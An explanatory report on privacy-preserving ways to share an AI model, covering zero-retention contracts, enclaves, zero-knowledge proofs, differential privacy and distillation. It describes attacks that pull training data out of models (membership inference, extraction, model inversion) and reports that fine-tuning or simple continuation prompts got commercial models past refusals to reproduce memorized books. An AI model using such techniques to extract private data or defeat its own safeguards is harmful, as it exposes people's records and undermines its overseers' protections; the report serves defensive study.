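# Querying a shared AI model without access to its training data: secure enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and related methods

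## What does it mean to share a model but not its training data?

Several techniques let one party use an AI model, or check a claim about it, while the party that trained the model keeps the training data to itself. Some rely on hardware, mainly processors with a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot look into, while others rely on cryptography and need no special chip. Cloud computing and cryptocurrencies drove much of their development, and researchers have adapted them to AI over the past decade. A hospital might want them because the law forbids it to share patient records, or an intelligence service because its data is classified. The techniques differ in what they protect, whom they protect it from, and how much they slow the model down.

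### Training, weights and inference

An AI model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A training program runs the model on an example from the data, compares the output with the right answer, and calculates whether raising each weight slightly would increase or decrease the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next example. After millions of examples, the result is a file containing the final weights. Inference means running the finished model on a new input to get an answer.

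Write D for the training data, w for the weights, x for a query and y for the answer. Then

w = Train(D)

y = f(w, x)

Only the first line contains D. Once the owner has computed w, it could delete the training data and the model would still give the same answers. A query uses the weights derived from the data, not the raw data, so the owner can share the model without sharing the data.

A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes whether it learned from a thousand photographs or a hundred million, so the weights are not a compressed copy of the training data in any ordinary sense. But their values depend on that data, and they can retain enough of it for someone who queries the model persistently to recover pieces from its answers, so withholding the files does not guarantee that their contents stay secret.

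### An example with three parties

Suppose an intelligence agency, A, has trained a model on classified satellite images. The model takes a photograph of an airfield and returns the number and type of aircraft on it. A will not release the training images because they would reveal how sharp its cameras are and which places it has been watching.

An allied agency, B, wants to use the model to analyze its own photographs. But if A saw which photographs B chose, A would learn what B is looking for.

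C is a rival state that wants to check a claim A has made about the model's output, and has no queries of its own. A has published a count of bombers at one of C's bases, and says the count came, unaltered, from a model it had declared to C under an earlier agreement. A is willing to let C check this, provided C learns nothing about how the model works, because C could use that knowledge to design camouflage that defeats the model.

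Four things are at stake between them:

- **The training data**, which belongs to A.
- **The weights**, also A's. Anyone who holds them can copy the model, run it without limit, search for inputs that fool it, and probe it for traces of the images.
- **The query**, which belongs to B, together with its answer.
- **The correctness of the answer**, which matters to everyone who relies on it, C included.

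Here, an answer y is "correct" if it equals f(w, x) for the weights the parties agreed on and the query at issue. If the model mistakes a plywood decoy for a bomber, the answer is still correct in this sense. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example: a computer can prove that it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. In the standard security terms the survey uses, the data, weights and query need confidentiality, which means keeping them secret, while correctness is a matter of integrity, which means freedom from tampering. The survey also lists availability, which means that the service stays up. None of the methods compared below can guarantee availability, because a host can always shut the service down.

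A is the data owner, B is the querying party, and the host is whoever has physical and administrative control of the machine that runs the model. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) similarly distinguishes developer, host and user, and notes that when the user is neither the developer nor the host, each party has reason to distrust the others. Hardware methods add the chip maker, and the other parties must trust its assurance that a processor is genuine and behaves as described.

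One party can hold several roles, and the assignment of roles determines whose information is exposed. If A hosts the model, it keeps its images and weights, but B has to hand over its photographs. If B hosts the model, it keeps its photographs, but A has to hand over its weights. If they rent a machine from a cloud company, they can trust each other somewhat less, but both have to trust the company. C is at a disadvantage in all three cases because every machine that could produce the count belongs to A, A's ally or a firm that A chose. The chip maker may not be neutral either if its headquarters are in A's country.

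### Why a contract may not be enough

The simplest remedy is for A and B to pick a cloud company that promises by contract to keep nothing they send. AI companies already sell a version of this, called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a promise not to retain prompts (users' inputs) or responses after the company has processed a request.

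A zero-retention promise gives customers some protection. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs in the New York Times's copyright suit, the order did not cover zero-retention customers of its API because, as the vendor Axoflow points out, OpenAI had never stored their data. But the promise only concerns what happens to a query after processing. During processing, an ordinary server holds the query in readable form, and anyone who controls the server can copy it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* lists further questions buyers should ask about zero retention, including whether it covers logs and telemetry, who controls the encryption keys, and which jurisdictions have authority over the machines.

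In 2026 the industrial security company Dragos tested promises of this kind. Moore (2026), its chief research officer, reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the company seeded about two million prompts with canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when anybody uses them. The tests ran from July to November, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Each prompt contained unique web links and login credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, so any use of a secret identified the prompt that somebody had read.

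Intruders broke into at least three companies that host models, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the intruders took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, reports that the requests stolen from the other two companies included some that Dragos had marked for zero retention. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

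Other leaks happened without a break-in. Many customers reach a model through a router, a company that forwards each request to a provider that runs the model, and a request may pass through several routers. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, stresses that every company along a route can see the full prompt and response, while the customer's privacy setting binds only the first company. One router was sending traffic to an undisclosed marketplace, and several hundred routes ran through a system that nobody could identify. In one marketplace, where the cheapest reseller wins the request, a reseller could turn on logging and keep the traffic it handled. The systems of one Chinese AI lab opened links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. Among prompts marked "no data collection" or zero retention, the share was about two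 thirds.

These results don't give a breach rate for the industry. Three is a minimum, because this test can't detect a thief who copies prompts but never tries the keys. The opened links are harder to interpret. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and visited some of them automatically. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties. That may well be true, but the system still logged and acted on parts of requests whose senders had asked for nothing to be kept. Dragos also recorded large American providers returning to links.

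Dragos and McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, both sell security services, so they benefit when people are alarmed. OpenRouter, a large router, had strong commercial reasons to play the findings down, but it acted on them. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model), some only as a precaution. It added that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

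For agency B, the breaches are more worrying than the bad faith. Nothing suggests that the three hacked companies meant to break their promises, and a stricter contract would not have kept the intruders out. B would also have had no way of noticing the breaches. Dragos noticed because it had planted fakes, which the companies' genuine customers had not done. B also cannot be sure it knows every firm that handles its query. DataGrail, a privacy company, reviewed the legal documents of 2,400 business software providers, and VentureBeat reports that 63.6% of those prominently advertising AI disclosed no outside AI processor. Some of these vendors presumably run their own models, so the figure overstates the concealment, but a customer cannot tell which ones from the contract.

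A contract works by letting the injured party sue. This may be tolerable for a bank that has lost some customer records. But if others learn which airfields B is watching, a lawsuit cannot make that secret again, and A and C may have no common court. The methods that follow aim for stronger protection. Gloria Z writes that a company offering commercial services of this type tries to prove that it cannot see the user's data, whereas it once would have tried to convince the user that it would not collect the data.

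### Threat models, hashes, signatures and commitments

The intruder, the logging reseller and the provider that opens links are different attackers with different powers. A threat model states who the attacker is and what the attacker can do, such as read network traffic, run software on the server, or open the case and attach probes to the circuit board. Calling a method secure means little without specifying the attacker. A cloud company's threat model often leaves out attackers who can physically tamper with the server, reasonably, because the company guards its own buildings. But if the host is C's intelligence service, physical tampering by the host is the main concern.

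Three cryptographic tools turn up in nearly all the methods.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing one weight among seven billion produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If A publishes the hash of its weight file, anyone who later receives a copy can check that it matches the original.

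A *digital signature* shows who vouches for a message. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a tag for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the tag fits the message, and nobody can feasibly make a valid tag without the private key. In an enclave, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash, and the chip maker vouches for the chip's key with a certificate. Gloria Z notes that without this certificate, a remote party learns only that some key signed the hash.

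A *commitment* fixes a secret without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. To commit to its weights w, A picks a long random number r, hashes w and r together, and gives C the result. C cannot recover the weights from the hash, and A cannot later produce different weights that match the hash. The random number matters when the secret is easy to guess. If B committed to one of 200 known airfields by hashing only its name, anyone could hash all 200 names and find the match.

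So A could give C a commitment on the day of their agreement, and could not later pass off another model as the declared one. The commitment alone does not show that the declared model produced the bomber count. To verify that, C also needs either a proof about the computation or a machine whose reports C trusts.

### Which method protects what

| Method | What it protects | From whom | How, in one line |
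|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment (enclave) | Weights, query and answer; also correctness | The host | The processor isolates the computation and signs a report of the software it loaded |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Correctness, while the weights stay hidden | Whoever ran the model and might lie about it; the weights stay hidden from whoever checks | A mathematical proof shows that the committed weights gave this answer |
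| Homomorphic encryption | Query and answer | The host, even when the host is also the data owner | The host computes on encrypted data that it cannot decrypt |
| Secure multi-party computation | Query and weights | The other parties to the computation | Each party works on scrambled shares and learns only the agreed result |
| Differential privacy | Individual training records | Anyone who sees the answers or the weights | Random noise during training limits how much one record can change the model |

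Each of these protections holds only under certain conditions. An enclave offers no protection if the host can exploit a flaw in the chip, or if the approved software itself sends the query elsewhere. Multi-party computation typically fails if enough of the parties pool their shares. A zero-knowledge proof does not hide B's photographs from A if A runs the model, and basic homomorphic encryption does not assure B that A used the right weights.

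Zero-knowledge proofs also slow computation by several orders of magnitude, according to Gloria Z, whereas Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run private AI services on enclaves. An enclave is therefore the obvious candidate for B, provided both agencies accept the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. C has more reason to insist on a proof, which does not require trusting A's hardware.

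Combining methods can fill some of the gaps. The OECD policy paper *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) makes the same point, but adds that the methods are "not silver bullets" and that balancing usefulness, efficiency and ease of use remains difficult. Combining differential privacy with another method matters particularly for A. Enclaves, proofs and both kinds of encrypted computation all give the same answer as the unprotected model, apart from some rounding. If that answer contains information about one of A's photographs, B receives that information too. Of the five methods in the table, only differential privacy is meant to limit this.

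## How much of the training data can be learned from the answers?

The model's answers can reveal information about A's training images, and neither an enclave nor a proof prevents this, even if it works perfectly. How much B can infer from the answers depends on how A trained the model, what the model returns, and what B already knows.

Researchers study this leakage with a few standard attacks. *Membership inference* tests whether a particular record was in the training data. *Extraction* gets a model to reproduce training text memorized in its weights. *Reconstruction*, also called model inversion, approximates the training records from the model's responses.

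### Was this record in the training data?

A model tends to fit its training examples better than new ones, and membership inference exploits the difference. The attacker already holds a candidate record and wants to know whether the data owner had it too. If C suspects that A has stolen one of C's reports, C could test a language model that A trained, and a positive result would mean that C has a leak.

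*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) traces membership inference to 2017, when researchers trained imitations of a target model to learn how its behavior differs between data it was trained on and data it wasn't. A version from 2018 that took less computation looked for records on which the model made small errors, but it raised many false alarms because some texts are easy for any model to predict. LiRA (2022) corrects for this by training many reference models, some with the candidate record and some without, and checking which group the target resembles.

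Even LiRA works poorly on large language models trained in a single pass over an enormous dataset. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to test how well it could do. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Repetition helped the attack. When they trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

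Most organizations would build a model on their own records by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialized dataset, usually in several passes. To identify training passages, Ilić and colleagues' attack compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its public original give to the correct next token (a word or word fragment). It does this at the points where the fine-tuned model predicts the wrong token, because fine-tuning has usually raised the probability of the correct token in training text even there. They tested the attack on GPT-2, a small, old model, with 10,000 passages from the training set and 10,000 from outside it. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside passages, the attack caught 66.3% of the training passages, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method.

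The attack finds far fewer training passages if A fine-tunes with LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. On news articles, Ilić and colleagues identified 82.6% of the training passages after full fine-tuning of GPT-2 and only 1.5% after LoRA. For Llama 2, with seven billion weights, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. This version of the attack needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, so it doesn't work on a service that returns only text.

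Even with a 1% false alarm rate, a positive result is less reliable when the attacker tests many reports and A has few of them. If C thinks there is an even chance that A has a report, a positive result at the 66.3% detection rate raises this to 98.5%. If C tests a thousand reports and expects A to have one of them, a report that tests positive has only about a 6% chance of being one A has.

Membership inference also works on image models. *Preserving the privacy of AI training data*, a University of Washington explainer by Amazon researchers, describes a 2023 test on a standard image classifier in which 97% of the images the attack flagged had been in the training set. But C would need a candidate image to test, and it presumably doesn't have A's satellite photographs.

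### Getting memorized text back out

In an extraction attack, the attacker can recover training text without already having the record. Researchers recovered passages of training text from GPT-2 in 2021 and from a version of ChatGPT in 2023. More recent work has mostly used famous books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get four commercial models to reproduce the first Harry Potter novel. They recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of it, depending on the model, although most of their experiments with other copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. Famous books are a poor guide to how much of a classified report could be extracted, because people copy and quote them all over the internet, so a training set may contain them many times.

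Medical records are a closer match. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices. They then gave the model varying amounts of information about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and compared it with the patient's real notes.

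When the prompt contained only public facts such as age, sex and occupation, 4.8% of the generated text matched the real notes word for word, and the attacker predicted the patient's diagnoses little better than chance. When the prompt contained the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor and the practice, all of which might appear on an appointment reminder, 95.9% of the outputs contained verbatim passages, drawn on average from almost three different notes. The AUC was 0.91 for identifying patients who had had an abortion and 0.82 for identifying those with HIV. To rule out guesses from age or sex, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on similar patients whose notes they had left out of training. The AUC for these patients, averaged over six diagnoses, was 0.22 lower.

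The study's conditions were close to a worst case. The notes still contained names, the model was trained on them three times, and it had no later training to refuse such requests. The study also included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. Boilerplate, such as lists of normal findings, made up 36% of the matching text. Still, the study shows how badly a specialized model can leak training data to somebody who knows a little about the target.

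Leakage was much weaker in a study where the model had no reason to produce names. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. The input contained names, but the plans did not need them. The researchers then supplied the real text leading up to a name, plus its first letter. One model with a billion weights completed the name correctly 91 times, compared with 25 times before fine-tuning, but the correct completions covered 15 distinct names in both cases. Among models with 8 to 12 billion weights, fine-tuning did not consistently increase leakage.

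The training goal probably explains much of the difference. Ronaghi and colleagues trained their model to continue patient notes, so its training directly rewarded reproducing them. A's aircraft counter is more like the German models, since it never has to produce a photograph.

### Reconstructing images from a classifier

A model's answers can reveal something about the images it was trained on. The attacker starts with an arbitrary image, checks how confident the model is that it shows a bomber, changes the image slightly, and keeps the changes that raise the confidence. After many rounds, the result may resemble the bombers in the training set. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes how early attacks recovered recognizable faces this way. Hiding the confidence scores isn't enough, because later attackers used only the labels, making small changes to an image and observing when its label changed.

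*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring this risk in military image classifiers. The tool generates images for each class, runs checks that include whether other AI models can recognize what the images show, and averages four of the resulting accuracy scores. On a public set of everyday images, an older design called VGG16 scored above 65%, which the paper classes as high risk, while ResNet50 scored below 55%, or low risk. Generating 100 images per class instead of 10 made little difference.

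These scores measure whether an attacker can work out what a class looks like, not whether it has recovered a particular photograph. An ally that already knows the model counts aircraft would learn little from a blurry image of a bomber. The secrets that matter to A are how sharp its cameras are and which places it watches. B could investigate the cameras' sharpness with ordinary queries, by blurring its own photographs step by step and noting when the count goes wrong. This would give B at least a hint of how much detail the training images contained.

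*AI in Defence*, by the defence company Thales, reports that exporting countries, including France, are cautious about sharing models because a foreign user might infer elements of the training data. Thales has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools against such attacks. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, a sceptical 2025 review, points out that one powerful attack recovers training records from the updates computed during training, so it does not apply when the attacker sees only the finished model.

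### Differential privacy

All of these results concern known attacks, and a better attack may appear next year. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack can learn about a single record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

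Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one record can't make any outcome much more likely. The number ε (epsilon), also called the privacy budget, limits the increase, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Suppose δ = 0 and C wants to know whether A trained on a certain report. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the model are at most e^ε times the odds before. If the odds were even, C's certainty is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). For ε = 1 this is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%.

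| ε | Highest possible certainty, starting from 50% | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

These are upper limits, and real attackers often fall well short of them. But at ε = 8 the guarantee alone gives C's target almost no protection. According to the Amazon researchers, guidance from the US standards agency NIST suggests that an ε below 1 generally keeps the risk low, while many real deployments use values between 1 and 10. They add that experiments have found useful protection against membership inference with ε as high as 3.

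The guarantee covers one record, and someone has to define what a record is. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' study had about 14 notes each. If ε is 1 per note and δ is 0, the bound for a patient with 14 notes is ε = 14, which gives no protection in practice. A hospital can treat all of a patient's notes as one record, but it then needs more noise for the same ε.

This is a serious limitation for agency A, because differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common. If A has forty photographs of one airfield, a guarantee for each photograph does little to hide A's interest in that airfield. It also does little to hide how sharp A's cameras are, since all of A's images share that sharpness.

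### Training with a privacy budget

The usual method, called DP-SGD, dates from 2016 and changes ordinary training in a few places. At each step, the training program does the following:

1. It draws a random batch of records, on average B of them.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record. The gradient is the list of adjustments to the weights that the record calls for.
3. It clips each gradient: if the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C. A gradient of length 5 with a limit of 1 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
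4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by B, and adjusts the weights.
5. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and training must stop before the total exceeds the budget.

As a formula, the adjustment is based on

g = (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²) ]

where gᵢ is the gradient of record i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, and N(0, σ²C²) is noise drawn separately for each weight from a bell curve with standard deviation σC. Clipping ensures that one record can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Random batches help too, because a record that is absent from a step leaves no trace in it.

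The noise is divided by the batch size, B, so at the same noise setting, the average over a batch of 500,000 records has 5,000 times less noise than the average over a batch of 100. This favors companies with huge datasets over an agency with a modest collection of images.

Google's VaultGemma is a language model with one billion weights, trained from scratch with differential privacy on web pages, code and scientific articles (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with batches of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The noise setting σ was 0.61, and the guarantee was ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Each copy of a repeated document counted as a separate record, so the guarantee for that document is weaker.

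### The cost in accuracy

Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
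| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team estimates that training with differential privacy sets a model back by roughly five years of progress. Part of Gemma 3's lead comes from its newer design and training recipe, so the table somewhat overstates how much differential privacy reduces performance. To test for memorization, the team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, exact or approximate, whereas all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy showed some.

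No larger successor to VaultGemma, trained from scratch with differential privacy, seems to have appeared. In June 2026 Google was still showcasing VaultGemma in a talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026). The talk was about private fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on public data is trained further on secret data, with differential privacy applied only to the secret data. This is more practical for most data owners. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on Google's software for private fine-tuning, reports that the company has fine-tuned models with several billion weights on thousands of machines.

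Fine-tuning with differential privacy can also make a model less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI. Most of those 124 covered things that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained on web text. They then asked the model to write articles on the same AI topics and used an automatic checker to count the correct claims. The share of correct claims was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model, which had not been trained on the articles, scored 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the fine-tuned model seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics.

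On science topics, which GPT-J's earlier training had partly covered, the drop was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5%. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. This follows from the definition, since a procedure that hides the influence of any one record can't learn much from a fact that occurs in only one. A's model would probably have the same trouble with a rare aircraft that appears in two photographs, which may be the aircraft B cares about most.

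Differential privacy also makes small image models less accurate. The Amazon researchers trained one to recognize handwritten letters and got 90% accuracy without it, 82% at ε = 3 and 78% at ε = 1.5.

### Cheaper defenses

A data owner can also reduce leakage with methods that offer no mathematical guarantee. The most reliable is to leave out the most sensitive records, because a model can't reveal a record it wasn't trained on, but finding them all is difficult. Ronaghi and colleagues caution that details such as a patient's job, town and family can still identify the person after a hospital has removed names. For satellite images, Thales suggests stripping the metadata, altering the pictures slightly and lowering their resolution. Lower resolution helps hide how sharp the cameras are, which differential privacy does not, but the model may then miss small aircraft.

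Removing duplicate text helps too. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, and 37.5% of the revealing, patient-specific passages that Ronaghi and colleagues recovered came from text that recurred in the patient's notes. But Szep and colleagues found that repetition explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often names leaked, so a record that appears only once isn't safe.

Filters on answers are weaker. The four commercial models that Ahmed and colleagues tested had safeguards against reciting books, but two recited them anyway when simply asked to continue the text. A filter that looks for exact copies also misses a paraphrased diagnosis. Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text, and the models reproduced up to 85–90%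 of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The refusals had hidden the memorized text without removing it. Letting B fine-tune the model is therefore risky for A, even if B never sees the weights.

Limiting the model to a small set of possible answers protects the training data better. If A's model returns one of 20 aircraft types and a count below 100, there are 2,000 possible answers, so each carries at most 11 bits of information. Ten thousand queries then yield at most 14 kilobytes, most of it about B's own photographs. A model that writes free text, or gives probabilities to many decimal places, can release far more per query.

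Limiting the number of queries lowers this ceiling further, and logs help to spot an attacker who sends thousands of slightly altered images. But A could also learn from the logs what B is looking for, which B wants to hide. To prevent this, both agencies could approve software that counts and screens the queries inside the enclave without showing them to A. A would then have to rely on crude rules, since its analysts could not look at a suspicious query themselves.

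### Copying the model through its answers

An attacker may want the model's abilities rather than its training data. In *distillation*, someone sends a model many queries, collects the answers, and trains a new model to give the same ones, without needing the original weights or data. If C obtained enough answers from A's aircraft counter, it could build an imitation and test its camouflage on that. Training A's model with differential privacy wouldn't stop C from making a copy that counts bombers. The privacy guarantee would still apply to a copy made only from the model's answers, limiting what it reveals about any single training record.

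In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that since late 2024 they have taken billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional blocks and terms of use by going through resellers known as "transfer stations" and spreading their requests over many providers.

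China rejected the charge. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's position that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that American companies distill Chinese models too, and that China will retaliate if Washington acts against its firms. The foreign ministry called the charge "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The two governments disagree more about access than about the technique. The advisory calls distillation legitimate and useful in research, and the commerce ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not address the alleged use of resellers to evade the blocks.

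The American agencies recommend that AI companies watch for unusual accounts and traffic, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If A has promised B a proof or an enclave report with every answer, it can't secretly alter any of them, because an altered answer would no longer equal f(w, x) for the agreed model and the check would fail. A could write the alteration into the agreed software, but B would then know about it and be unsure which of its aircraft counts were deliberately wrong.

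## How does an enclave run a model that its host cannot read?

Limits on the answers help protect A's training images, but they don't protect A's weights or B's photographs while the model is running. An ordinary server has to decrypt both before it can compute with them, and its operating system can read the memory of every program. If several virtual machines (simulated computers) share the server, the program that manages them, called the hypervisor, can read the memory of each. An enclave keeps the decrypted copies in memory that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read.

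### Isolation and memory encryption

The processor records which parts of memory belong to the enclave and blocks all other software from reading or changing them. It also switches off the tools programmers use to inspect a running program. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists breakpoints, traces and counters among these tools.

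Even if the host's software is blocked from reading the enclave's memory, someone who opens the case could attach probes to the wires between the processor and the memory chips. The processor therefore encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when it comes back. This makes a physical attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The hardware holds the encryption key, which the host's software never has, and also the key that signs the enclave's reports.

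Intel's SGX, an early version of this technology, isolates a single program. This keeps the trusted computing base small, but *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) attributes SGX's limited adoption to complicated development, poor compatibility with existing software and slow performance. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA instead isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so a company can move its existing AI software into a confidential virtual machine without rewriting it.

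The drawback is that A and B now have to trust a whole operating system and everything that can control it. Many companies manage their servers with a program called Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data. The processor doesn't prevent this, because the command runs inside the protected area. Their system, EnclaveX, gives decryption keys only to an approved program and disables the functions that copy the virtual machine's memory to a file. A and B could also insist on software with no remote login.

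### Extending the enclave to a graphics processor

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. A GPU is a separate chip with its own memory, so an enclave in the main processor doesn't cover it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs that extend the enclave's protection to the GPU.

In the first, the GPU has its own isolation, encryption and signed reports. The owner of the weights can encrypt them so that only the GPU can decrypt them, and the main processor passes the encrypted file to the GPU. Or an enclave in the main processor can decrypt the weights, re-encrypt them with a key it shares with the GPU, and send them across. NVIDIA's AI chips use this two-enclave arrangement.

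The second design is for GPUs without such features. Either the hardware lets only the main processor's enclave communicate with the GPU, or the owner treats the whole virtual machine, including the GPU, as the enclave. Data travels between the chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the design is "not airtight". It might be good enough on a machine that A's ally guards, but not on one where the host may tap the connection.

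On NVIDIA's hardware, the two enclaves set up a shared encryption key when they start. The GPU can't access the main processor's protected memory, so all data passes through a *bounce buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that both chips can use. The main processor encrypts the data and copies it into the buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Results return the same way. The host can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted.

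*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that once the data reaches the GPU, it stays unencrypted in the GPU's memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) also describes that memory as protected by access controls, not by encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes it as encrypted but does not examine the system's security. Whether the memory is encrypted matters little against the host's software, which the access controls block. It could matter to A if the host has a laboratory that can take chips apart.

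Models too big for one GPU need several, which exchange partial results over fast links called NVLink. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their white paper. On Hopper, NVIDIA's 2022 GPU generation, the links carry unencrypted data even in confidential mode, and the host has to assign the whole group of GPUs to one customer. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the data on these links. Yin and Wang ran two customers at once on separate pairs of GPUs in one Blackwell server, and each customer could see only its own pair.

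They also found that the host still runs the software that sets up the switches between the GPUs, and that a customer cannot check that software or the routes it has set. Encryption should make a misrouted message unreadable, but A and B would be relying on a component that the signed reports don't cover.

### One query from B to A's model

Suppose A's aircraft counter runs on a rented machine with one Blackwell GPU, and both agencies have read and approved the software. In a design like Pattern Labs and Anthropic's, a query goes through these steps:

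1. A encrypts its weights and uploads them. The host stores a file it cannot read.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine containing the approved program. This is a general-purpose loader with no secrets in it, since anyone with a copy could take it apart.
3. The main processor and the GPU produce signed reports. A's key server checks them and sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open.
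4. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them through the bounce buffer to the GPU, which keeps them for later queries.
5. B checks the signed reports too, and gets from them a public key whose private half exists only in the enclave. B uses it to encrypt the photograph.
6. The host forwards the encrypted photograph. The enclave decrypts it, converts it into numbers and sends those through the bounce buffer.
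7. The GPU computes y = f(w, x), in this case "14 bombers". The answer goes back through the bounce buffer, and the enclave encrypts it for B.

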